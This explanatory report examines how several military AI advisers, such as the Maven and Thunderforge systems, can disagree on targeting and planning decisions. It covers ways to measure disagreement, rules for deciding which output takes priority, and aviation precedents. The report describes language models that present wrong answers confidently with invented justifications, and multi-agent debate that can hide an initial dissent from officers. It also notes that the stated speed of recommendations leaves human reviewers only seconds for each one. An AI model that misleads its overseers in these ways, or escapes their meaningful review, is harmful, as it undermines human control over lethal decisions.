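# Conflicting advice from military AI: which output takes priority, when a human must review, and who is responsible

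## How several AI advisers come to bear on one military decision

A military decision support system is software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Armed forces have used such software for decades, for example in air defence, but the number of separate advisers behind a single decision has grown. An *adviser* here is any source of a recommendation or assessment, whether an AI model, a sensor system, a database or a human analyst. Advisers disagree when their outputs on the same question differ or imply different actions. For example, one image model may label a building a barracks while another labels it a school, and an officer may have an hour to decide how to handle the conflict.

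A decision support system may find a target, rank it and propose the bomb, but a person has to order the strike. An autonomous weapon, by the Red Cross definition that Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) use in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone has activated it. The difference can become small in practice. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support", because using it assumes that the software strengthens human judgement, and they describe a risk that people in the targeting process stop thinking critically about what the software gives them.

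### From an image to an order

Suppose a drone films a walled compound with three trucks in the yard. Computer vision software trained on labelled images draws a box around each truck and assigns it a class, a step called detection. In public demonstrations of the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform Palantir built for the Pentagon, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, 2026).

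In the next step, fusion, the platform combines the detection with its other data on the same spot, such as radar returns, infrared images, intercepted signals, or an old database entry on what the building was used for. If the compound looks hostile in the combined data, an analyst or a program nominates it, which means adding it to a list of candidate targets with coordinates and a rank.

TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* relays a BBC report in which people familiar with the work said that satellite and drone data passed from Maven to large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. The models helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Futurism's *Killer Claude*, citing the Washington Post's sources, adds that the system produced precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance.

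Someone then has to choose a weapon. Planners use the term *weaponeering* for calculating what a given weapon would do to a given target. Maven has a component, the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", that proposes both the platform and the munition.

Staff also check whether the proposal is lawful and how it might harm civilians. They ask whether the compound is a military objective, who lives next door, and whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the military gain. Palantir says it has added AI agents to check one step of the process that the company does not itself run, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Approval comes last and stays with soldiers, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Newsbeast's *Πόλεμος με τη συμμετοχή της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*.

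In real targeting, the steps usually run in a cycle rather than a straight line, and a failed check can send the compound back to the analysts. But each step passes on a conclusion and leaves out most of the evidence. A one-page report can include "storage site, three military trucks, high priority", but its design determines whether it also includes that one of the image models labelled the trucks as farm vehicles. A disagreement at detection can therefore be lost well before anyone with authority reads about the compound.

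### The Maven Smart System in late 2026

Maven began in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The government owns the platform. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that it now brings together intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts across the services and some allies. An agreement that took effect on 1 October 2026 opened it to every command in the Marine Corps. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's digital and AI chief, as saying in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Analysts who once compared the outputs of several systems by hand may now get one merged picture.

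Officials have given these figures for its use:

- James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, as Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.
- Defense officials told reporters that they had used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, and that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill gives both numbers).
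- Stanley said that Maven helped US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That comes to about 340 a day.
- Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that ran Maven, said at a Palantir conference in March that it can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. He also said that by June it would start sending commanders intelligence that "no human hands" had helped to produce.

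Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on CBS in October that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Clubic notes that Sankar sells the product.

The officials' and the vendor's numbers all measure volume and speed, and none is an error rate. At the stated capacity of 1,000 recommendations an hour, a single reviewer would have 3.6 seconds for each one and could do little more than read its heading.

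The language models inside Maven have changed during the year, and accounts differ on when. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. On 20 March, about three weeks after the campaign began, a Marine Corps colonel said that his service would run Maven without Claude, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Two headquarters could therefore both be using Maven, but with different models.

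The reason was a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons; the Pentagon refused the terms and declared the company a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources said the department still used Claude for intelligence analysis, and to support operations against Iran, until about a week before its report in the autumn. They also described Claude as part of Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. By all accounts, the change was complete by mid-October. "It's already been replaced," Sankar said (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced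 Anthropic's AI*). He said the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and Nvidia's Nemotron.

That widening began on 1 May 2026, when the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, the start-up Reflection and, some hours later, Oracle. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that the agreements cover Impact Level 6, meaning networks for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The word "clears" is a slight overstatement, because some of the firms were still settling their contracts and DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had full authorisation to operate on those networks. Several of the firms mainly supply chips or cloud computing, so the agreements do not provide eight opinions on every target.

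Michael has said he wanted more than one supplier because the Pentagon had relied on a single model, that model might fall behind its rivals, and its maker might refuse the department's terms. He did not say that one model should check another, though a multi-model platform makes that possible. The models could also contradict each other before anyone has decided how to handle it. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the Pentagon went from one vendor to eight without adding the staff, facilities or legal capacity to evaluate what it was getting.

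### Thunderforge's digital staff

Maven is best known for producing individual targets, while Thunderforge produces plans. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's outreach office to Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead the Thunderforge project. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* reported that Scale and Microsoft supply the language models and the defence company Anduril supplies data-sharing software. The first users are the military headquarters for the Pacific and for Europe. DIU and Scale said that the system would automate staff work, help draft plans and wargame alternative courses of action.

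It does this with agents, which are language models with a task and tools, such as access to a database or a simulator. Scale describes each agent as a digital staff officer, and the agents draw on a range of models. According to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, the agents critique war plans across different military domains, run analyses in parallel and flag weaknesses that human planners missed. So disagreement is part of the design, as it is in a good human staff.

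It is less clear how much of the objections the planner sees. Dan Tadross of Scale says that the agents fuse their separate analyses into "a more comprehensive view for operational planners to consider". This is often done by an orchestrator, a program that hands out subtasks and assembles the results, and the combined view can omit the minority opinion. Bryce Goodman, who leads the project at DIU, acknowledges another problem, which is that a language model may present a convincing plan that, on inspection, sends a warship through the middle of Australia.

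Most of the evidence on results comes from the vendor. Scale AI's sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, reports a 36% saving in planning time. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an item about Scale's eBook, attributes the figure to independent testing by an unnamed "leading defense research organization" and adds that the plans were at least as good as those of control groups. Without the tester's name, the number of teams or the task, the figure remains a sales claim. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) describes a planned capability, in which the agents "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight to test each course of action. In June 2026 the Pentagon also launched Agent Network, which is intended to link AI agents for work that includes predictive targeting (MeriTalk, *DOD Launches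 Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*).

### Where the advice conflicts

In systems like these, advice can conflict in five places.

1. Two models give different answers to one question. Michael says that users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, much faster than either. Models also differ in their mistakes: each fails in its own characteristic ways, as Scientific American puts it, so long experience with one may be little help in spotting the errors of the next.

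2. One model gives different answers on repeated runs. Older rule-based software cannot do this. A program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed returns the same range every time. Language models usually pick each next word partly by chance, and the same question, put twice, can bring back two different assessments. An analyst who asks only once will never know.

3. A stored record contradicts fresh sensor data. The database has the building as a barracks; this morning's video shows children in the yard. Reuters blamed outdated and unverified intelligence for the missile strike that destroyed a girls' school in Iran, according to *Anthropic labeled a national security risk by department of defense over safeguards*.

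4. A model contradicts a human analyst. It would be convenient if one of the two were always the better judge, but it depends on the question. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that data about combat is scarce and often skewed by where the sensors are or by enemy deception. Where that is so, an analyst who understands the context may be worth more than the model. The same researchers warn that a language model can present a wrong answer confidently and invent a justification for it, which makes the analyst's dissent harder to sustain.

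5. Advisers have different aims. A weapon recommender that engineers built to maximise the chance of destroying a target may propose a large bomb. A tool for estimating civilian harm may indicate that any large bomb on that street would kill the neighbours. Both can be right. They answer different questions, and the conflict appears only when someone has to act, so no improvement in the accuracy of either would remove it.

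### Three models and one compound

In a hypothetical case, three image models each label the same compound as military or civilian. Each model labels 90% of military compounds and 20% of civilian compounds as military. Of all compounds in the area, 20% are military. Two of the models label this compound military, and one labels it civilian.

Among 100 compounds in the area, 20 are military and 80 are civilian. At those percentages, one model working alone flags 18 of the military compounds and misses two. It also flags 16 of the civilian compounds, so 16 of its 34 flags are false alarms.

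Now suppose the commander has three such models, and two label the compound "military" while one labels it "civilian". Which should take priority, the majority label or the single "civilian" label, given the harm a mistaken strike would do? Must a person review the compound before any further step toward a strike, and would that still be required if all three models had returned "military"? If the strike goes ahead and the compound turns out to have been someone's home, who is responsible?

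## What counts as disagreement, and how to measure it

Two "military" labels and one "civilian" label on the same compound pose a problem similar to one that aviation engineers took up in the late 1990s, when cockpits were gaining second warning systems for hazards that an older system already covered. The two systems did not always alert together, which engineers call alert dissonance. Song's 2002 MIT doctoral thesis, *Modeling, analyzing, and mitigating dissonance between alerting systems*, defines it as information from different alerting systems that suggests different threat levels, different actions to resolve the hazard, or both.

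Two outputs can differ without conflicting. Kuchar (1998), in *White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems*, gave the example of an older terrain warning system and an enhanced one that works independently of it. Pilots learn in training to expect the enhanced system to alert first, as its engineers intended, so an alert from it while the older system is silent is not a conflict. A conflict arises when the pilot cannot follow both systems, for instance when one commands a climb and the other a descent, or when one raises its hazard level while the other lowers it. The older system can also alert first if an error in the terrain database keeps the enhanced one silent, and the pilot may then distrust a correct warning because the order is unexpected.

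Targeting software could have planned differences of the same kind. A coarse model might flag 200 buildings in a district, and a finer model might clear 150 of them. The two models would differ on those 150 buildings, as their designers intended.

Song attributed dissonance to sensor error and differences in logic. Two systems with different logic apply different rules, so they can disagree even when both have accurate data and neither has made a mistake. Suppose one system alerts when the time to impact is short and another when the distance is short. A distant aircraft that is closing fast sets off only the first, and a near one that is closing slowly sets off only the second. Designers know these rules in advance, so Song could work out mathematically which conditions would produce dissonance. For sensor error, Song and Kuchar (2003) estimated the probability of dissonance in *Dissonance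 between multiple alerting systems. I. Modeling and analysis*.

That method transfers only partly to image models. A neural network has no written rule for "barracks", so engineers would have to find the conditions under which two models disagree by testing both on the same images. The approach to consequences in the companion paper, Song and Kuchar's *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. II. Avoidance and mitigation* (2003), carries over better. Song and Kuchar reasoned backwards from dangerous outcomes to the situations in which dissonance could lead to them, then looked for changes to the alert thresholds or to how the operator controls the process. They did not try to remove every disagreement. Similarly, a dispute over "barracks" or "school" is worth an officer's time, but one over whether the compound's yard holds two trucks or three may not be.

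### Vote split, vote entropy and spread

The simplest measure is the vote split, here two against one. It needs nothing but labels, and anyone can understand it.

Vote entropy turns the split into a single number. For each label, take the share *p* of the models that chose it, multiply *p* by its base-2 logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

For two votes against one, the entropy is 2/3 × 0.585 + 1/3 × 1.585, or about 0.918 bits. Unanimity gives 0, and an even split between two labels gives 1 bit. With three models and two labels, the only possible values are 0 and 0.918, so entropy adds no information beyond the vote split. It becomes useful with more models or more labels. Five models that divide four to one have an entropy of 0.722 bits, and three models that return three different labels have 1.585 bits.

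Entropy also doesn't reflect which label got more votes or how many votes were cast. Two votes for "military" and one for "civilian" have the same entropy as the reverse, though nobody planning a strike would treat the two cases alike. Twenty votes against ten have the same entropy as two against one.

If the models output probabilities, disagreement can also be measured by the spread, which is the highest probability minus the lowest. Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.30 that the compound is military. With a cut-off of 0.5, the vote is two to one and the spread is 0.60. If the probabilities were 0.55, 0.52 and 0.48, the vote and the entropy would be the same, but the spread would be only 0.07. In the first case, one model's estimate differs sharply from the other two. In the second, all three estimates are close to 0.5, so no model strongly favors either label,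 and a cut-off of 0.6 would have made the vote unanimous for "civilian".

Using spread to measure disagreement assumes that 0.80 means the same thing from each model. This is true only if about 80% of the compounds that each model scores at 0.80 turn out to be military, which someone has to check against known cases.

### Disagreement about what to do

Suppose staff may nominate a compound as a target only if the probability that it is military is at least 0.90. If two models estimate that probability at 0.60 and 0.85, they differ widely, but both estimates keep the compound off the list. Estimates of 0.89 and 0.91 are almost the same, but only the second allows staff to nominate the compound.

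| Stated probabilities | Vote at a cut-off of 0.5 | Entropy (bits) | Spread | Act if nomination requires 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.30 | 2 to 1 | 0.918 | 0.60 | One nominates, two do not |
| 0.55, 0.52, 0.48 | 2 to 1 | 0.918 | 0.07 | None nominates |
| 0.60, 0.85 | 2 to 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Neither nominates |
| 0.89, 0.91 | 2 to 0 | 0 | 0.02 | One nominates, one does not |

Software that alerted an officer only to large spreads would flag the pair that makes no difference to the list and miss the pair that does. Disagreement about action is therefore the more important kind for a decision support system. A gap of 0.02 can fairly be called noise, but whether the compound goes on the list would still depend on which of the two models the software happened to consult. The officer ought to know that the case is so close to the threshold.

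This measure depends on the list of possible acts. If the staff also order a second drone flight over any compound at 0.80 or above, 0.60 and 0.85 no longer lead to the same act. Changing the rules for acting therefore changes which cases count as disagreements, even when no model's output has changed.

Some conflicts, such as the one between the weapon recommender and the civilian-harm tool, have no votes to count or spread to measure, so they can be detected only by comparing the actions each output supports. All these measures compare outputs before they are merged. Some combination methods, such as Dempster–Shafer theory, also calculate a measure of conflict while merging the outputs.

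### Comparing written advice

Plans and assessments in prose are harder to compare than labels. Two plans may differ only in wording, as when one proposes to close the coast road before dawn and the other to block the coastal highway by first light. Two assessments may also advise against striking a compound for different reasons, one because the building is a school and the other because the trucks are decoys. If new imagery shows that the trucks are real, only the first objection remains. An officer who had seen only the shared recommendation would not have known that the assessments contradicted each other about the site.

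Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, tried to measure differences in meaning automatically. They used BERTScore, a program that represents each word in context as a list of numbers, pairs it with the nearest match in the other text and calculates the texts' overall similarity. They subtracted that similarity from 1, so identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. To interpret the scores, they deliberately altered sample answers. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, reordering the text 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They took scores of 0.25 and above as a sign of some real difference in meaning.

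They then gave five models a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked for advice to the president. In each simulation, a model answered the same prompt 20 times, and the researchers scored all 190 pairs of answers for inconsistency. Every model's answers differed more than rewording could explain. For example, two of GPT-4's answers scored 0.73. One recommends withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs, while the other recommends letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese maritime militia, but both begin by going to the United Nations. The score measures only the overall distance between two texts, so a reader has to compare them to find out which difference would matter at sea.

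Some of this comes from temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. The main experiment used the default, 1.0. Inconsistency fell at lower settings, but even at 0.2 the answers differed in more than wording. With temperature at zero, 20 paraphrases of the prompt still produced different advice, which for most of the models varied about as much as answers at 0.2. In the detailed results, changing the prompt caused more inconsistency than temperature only when the change was larger, such as a different crisis or a different role for the model, although the paper's abstract claims that equivalent rewordings can do so too. Answers varied less when the prompt asked for a response to one specific incident.

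### How far newer models agree

The five models in that experiment are now old. The closest repeat on newer models is a test by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, the company that leads Thunderforge. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 151 expert-written scenarios. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the decision-maker's country and adding sentences that raised the pressure, and each model answered each prompt five times. The models chose from a fixed list of answers, so the test is not an exact repeat. In the escalation scenarios, they had five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons.

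All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. Picking at random among five options would give five matching answers about once in 625 prompts, so the models clearly tend toward particular answers. But an analyst who asks once may well get the minority answer. In the paper's example, Llama 4 Maverick recommended threatening conventional force four times and using it once, an entropy of 0.722 bits. The researchers shuffled the order of the options on every run, so some of this variation may come from a tendency to choose whichever option is listed first rather than from chance.

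When a second model contradicts the first, an analyst might therefore have gotten the same contradiction by asking the first model again. To separate differences between models from this variation within a model, Jensen and colleagues took each pair of models and randomly reassigned their answers between them thousands of times, then checked whether the real difference was larger than the shuffled ones. It was larger for 27 of the 28 pairs on escalation, 10 on arms control, 5 on preventing other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and none on whether to build one's own. Each of the last three sets had only a third as many scenarios as escalation, which also makes differences harder to detect. Still, how much two models disagree seems to depend heavily on the subject.

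The models differed widely on escalation. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so in 23%. Gemini chose no escalation most often (58%) but also chose nuclear use most often (1.9%), a pattern that an average would hide. These figures don't show which model gave the best advice, because the scenarios have no correct answers.

Two studies of older models show how the choice of measure changes the result. In one of them, *The Prompt War* (2025), Chupilkin asked five models to score from 0 to 100 whether they would order an invasion of a neighbouring country. He varied seven factors, such as the chance of victory and the expected deaths, in all 128 combinations, and ran each one 100 times per model. The mean score was 2.1 for GPT-4o and 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini, from the same maker as GPT-4o, averaged 32.7.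 Chupilkin stresses how consistent the models were, since most of them responded to the same factors, above all domestic support and the chance of victory, although a better chance of victory lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. A planner who used the scores to rank situations would therefore find that most of the models largely agreed. A planner who acted on any score above 50 would find a large difference, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 50 in 36.7% of runs and GPT-4o in 0.1%.

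Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most warlike model on one set of questions, was among the more restrained on an earlier benchmark from the think tank and Scale AI. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and expanded them to 66,473 questions by swapping countries. Of the seven models they tested, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B were significantly more escalatory than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, also warns that restraint in one context may not carry over to the next. A headquarters therefore cannot label one model cautious and another aggressive based on a single test.

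### When models talk to each other first

Disagreement is harder to measure when models share their reasoning before giving a final answer, as the agents in a planning system may do. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, give an example in which three models answer a maths problem with 17, 17 and 13. After they read one another's reasoning, one of the first two switches to 13, the correct answer, so the vote is still two to one but the majority has changed. In their experiments with knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B changed 64 of 100 answers after such an exchange and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%, while DeepSeek-R1 changed one answer. These exchanges can improve answers, but the votes that follow are no longer independent, and a unanimous result may mean that one model's reasoning changed the others' answers. If the system keeps only the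 last round, an officer cannot see that the models first disagreed.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, had groups of models debate exam questions in mathematics, medicine, programming and general knowledge, and tested how well various estimates of uncertainty separated wrong final answers from right ones. Debate made the answers more accurate, but it made uncertainty estimates based only on the final answer less reliable. The researchers' alternative takes the probability that each model gave to its own words at every turn, adjusts it for the other models' confidence, and averages over the whole exchange.

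They scored each method by the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one, where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. The best older method averaged 63.0 with Llama 4 Scout and 64.9 with GPT-4o mini, while their method reached 74.9 and 74.0. About two-thirds of the gain came from averaging over the whole exchange, without the adjustment. These are small models and questions with known answers, so nobody should apply the figures to war plans. An orchestrator should still keep the intermediate answers, which takes little effort.

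### Abstentions and unequal information

Suppose two models label the compound "military" and the third returns no label. If the software drops the blank, it records a unanimous vote and an entropy of zero. If it counts the blank as a separate answer, it records an entropy of 0.918 bits, the same as if the third model had answered "civilian".

Which is right depends on why the answer is missing. If cloud hid the site, the program ran out of time, or the model declined because its maker restricts work on weapons, the blank carries no information about the compound, though the officer should still know that only two advisers answered. But if the model examined a clear image and found it insufficient, the blank is a judgement, and it contradicts any model that reports 0.95 from the same image. A decision support system should therefore store the reason along with the blank.

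The 2026 nuclear benchmark does some of this. Jensen and colleagues recorded explicit refusals on safety or ethical grounds separately from failures, such as answers that hit the length limit. Both were rare. GLM had the most, with a little over 200 failures and five refusals in about 47,600 attempts. But the main test had no "cannot tell" option, so an uncertain model had to pick an answer or refuse. The researchers reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added as an option, because a fixed list can leave out the answer a model would otherwise give.

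Models can also give different outputs because they have different information. Suppose one model has only the old database entry and gives 0.90, while another has only this morning's video and gives 0.30. Both outputs may be reasonable given the evidence each model had. They may also describe different times, since a building can have been a barracks last year and be a school today. The software should attach a date and a list of the evidence used to each output before anyone counts the difference as disagreement.

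The analyst can then test for the cause by giving both models all the evidence and asking again several times, since a single repeat could differ by chance. If the answers converge, the models disagreed because they had different information, and the remedy is to find out which record is out of date. If the answers still differ, the models weigh the same evidence differently, which is Song's difference in logic, and more data of the same kind may not resolve the disagreement. The analyst should also keep the first answers, because once both models have read the database entry, an error in it can mislead both, and they may then agree on a wrong label.

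## Rules that decide whose output takes priority

A priority rule sets in advance whose output prevails when advisers disagree, for example when two models label the same evidence differently. A combination rule, such as voting or weighting, instead merges several outputs into one. Under a priority rule, one adviser's output stands unchanged, so an investigator can later identify which adviser the staff followed. Fixing the rule in advance also keeps an officer from picking whichever label suits the plan.

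### Preventing a conflict or resolving it

Some rules keep a conflict from arising, and others settle it afterwards. The difference is easy to see in the scheme that Kuchar drew up for alerting systems with overlapping duties. He described three modes of operation:

- In simultaneous operation, both systems run all the time, as the two terrain warning systems do. If one misses a hazard, the other may catch it.
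- In complete inhibition, only one system runs at a time. Kuchar's example was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of other aircraft. It would raise needless alarms when two aircraft approach closely spaced parallel runways, so designers could switch it off for the approach and let a specialised system take over.
- In partitioned operation, both systems run but each hazard belongs to only one of them. The specialised system would watch the aircraft on the neighbouring approach, and TCAS would watch all other traffic.

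Inhibition and partition prevent conflict because only one system produces an alert about any given hazard. When systems operate simultaneously, one may alert while the other does not, and the pilot needs some basis for choosing between them. Designers can reduce the problem by letting only one system give commands. The enhanced terrain system, for instance, shows the pilot where the ground is, while the older system gives the command to pull up. Kuchar concluded that some form of prioritisation is necessary where both systems give commands, and in 1998 he listed guidelines for it as a subject for further research.

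A rule that prevents conflicting advice by running only one system also hides what the other systems would have reported. If the software runs only one of three image models on a compound, the officer has no conflict to resolve but also no way of knowing that another model would have labelled the compound civilian.

### A fixed ranking

The simplest rule ranks the advisers. The system uses the highest-ranked adviser's output and goes down the list only when that adviser returns nothing. Written orders often work this way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Data Network Operations* (2014), a US manual on sharing tactical data between the services, takes precedence over any guidance that conflicts with it, and users are supposed to report every such conflict to the Joint Staff. A decision support system could likewise apply the ranking at once and log the disagreement for someone to examine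 later.

An officer can learn a short ranked list of systems quickly, and two headquarters with the same list and the same outputs will settle a conflict in the same way. But if the top-ranked system always returns an answer, the others never affect the result, even if they all disagree with it.

Suppose a headquarters ranks its target database above live video because analysts have checked the entries. If a barracks is then put to another use, the database may still list it as a barracks while the video shows children in the yard. The ranking would give priority to the outdated entry. A ranking reflects how reliable each source usually is, so it fails when something specific to the case makes the higher-ranked source wrong. Planners can add exceptions, such as removing an entry's priority after six months, but a long list of exceptions is hard to apply under pressure.

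### Division by subject

When advisers answer different questions, each one's output can take priority on its own question. Dividing priority this way would resolve the conflict between the weapon recommender and the civilian-harm tool over a large bomb. The harm tool would limit the effect outside the compound, and the recommender would choose among the weapons that stay within that limit. If none do, it would propose nothing. The tools would no longer conflict, because each one's output would be an input or a limit for the other.

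This is Kuchar's partitioned mode, and it fails when a single action has to deal with two hazards. In his example, the procedure for a conflict on a parallel approach is a climbing turn, while TCAS commands a climb because of a third aircraft. TCAS bases its calculation on a climb without a turn, so a climbing turn may not give enough vertical separation. Each manoeuvre suits its own hazard, but the pilot still needs to know which one to fly.

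Handovers between systems are another weak point. One system may raise an alert just before responsibility passes to a second system that does not classify the same aircraft as a threat. Similarly, a truck leaving a hospital's grounds could pass from a no-strike tool to an image model, changing its status even though nothing about the truck had changed. Kuchar wanted designers to consider hysteresis, a margin in the switching criteria that stops a borderline case from passing back and forth.

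Song's stricter remedy is to limit in advance what one system may recommend. Her thesis identified the conditions that manoeuvres from a proposed second system, Airborne Conflict Management, would have to meet to avoid this kind of conflict with TCAS. The equivalent in planning software would be a route planner that cannot propose a road the civilian-harm tool has closed. Engineers would need to know both systems' rules well enough to write the limits, which is realistic for TCAS but much less so for two language models.

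### The best data

Another approach is to follow whichever adviser has the best data on the case at hand. Armed forces have long done this on tactical data links, the networks over which ships, aircraft and ground units share what their sensors detect. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014) describes the most widely known of them, Link 16, whose users mostly exchange tracks, each a running record of one detected object.

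If a destroyer and a radar aircraft both reported the same jet, other units might see two jets on their screens. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reporting responsibility and correlation algorithms determine which unit reports the track. In correlation, software compares tracks and checks whether they belong to one object. If they do, the unit with the better position data normally takes responsibility for reporting, and the other keeps its own track but does not transmit it. If the tracks later move apart, the software can separate them again. The network therefore prevents most conflicts over position by having only one unit report at a time.

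The method works less well for identity. The destroyer might identify the jet as hostile while the radar aircraft identifies it as a civilian airliner. Position quality measures how precisely a unit knows the jet's location, so it gives no reason to trust that unit's identification. The destroyer may have the sharper radar while the radar aircraft has the reply from the jet's transponder, the radio that identifies it. The Joint Chiefs' manual therefore puts a person in charge of such cases, a joint track data coordinator, who identifies track conflicts, tells the units about them and helps resolve anomalies. These anomalies can come from incompatible systems, different versions of the message standard or an operator's mistake.

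A rule that ranks AI advisers by data quality would have the same weakness. The sharpest image of a compound may be a year old and the newest one blurred. Resolution matters more for counting trucks, while date matters more for deciding whether the building is still a barracks. A staff that ranks its data by quality therefore has to specify which question the data must answer. A model's confidence score is a poor substitute for this ranking, because a model with bad data may be as likely to report 0.95 as one with good data.

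### The most cautious output

A cautious rule gives priority to the output that implies the least dangerous action. If any of three image models labels a compound civilian, the compound stays off the target list, whatever the other two return. Nobody has to judge which model is better, and a single dissenting output is enough to stop an irreversible act.

Requiring all the models to agree means missing more real targets. In the earlier example, one model alone flags 18 of the 20 military compounds and 16 of the 80 civilian ones. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, which they seldom are, all three would flag about 15 of the military compounds and fewer than one of the civilian ones. That may be a good trade. With ten such models, however, all ten would flag only about 7 of the 20 military compounds, and each additional model would lower that number. An enemy who learned of the rule could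 also protect a real barracks by deceiving just one model.

It can also be unclear which action is more cautious. A radar contact that closes on a warship may be an airliner or an attacking aircraft, so holding fire reduces the risk to any passengers but increases the risk to the crew. The rule gives no answer until someone decides whose risk it is meant to reduce. It also doesn't help when two advisers recommend opposite actions that are equally dangerous if wrong, such as a climb and a descent.

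### A person over a machine, or the reverse

Many people's first instinct is that a human adviser should take priority over a machine, and a person may indeed know things that no sensor records and can explain the advice. Giving the machine priority suits situations where it has better information or only seconds remain. In 2002, two crews faced the same emergency with different rules about which to follow.

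The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) and the US aviation regulator's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* (FAA) reconstruct the collision near Überlingen from flight recorders, radio traffic and radar. On the night of 1 July, a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at a right angle.

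Zurich controlled the airspace, and one controller was working there alone while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. He was also guiding a late Airbus towards Friedrichshafen, so he had to walk to a second radar screen ten feet away. Maintenance work had shut down the main telephone system and his visual alarm for converging aircraft. A controller in Karlsruhe, whose own alarm had gone off, tried three times to call him but could not get through.

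Both aircraft carried TCAS, which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates the time until the closest approach. At that height it issues a traffic advisory at 48 seconds, which is a warning to look for the other aircraft, and a resolution advisory at 35 seconds, which is a command to climb or descend. The units in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend".

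Both crews received the traffic advisory fifty seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later the controller, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. After another seven seconds, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned duties on that flight, pointed out the climb command. "He is guiding us down," the commander replied, meaning the controller. The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the command and began to descend.

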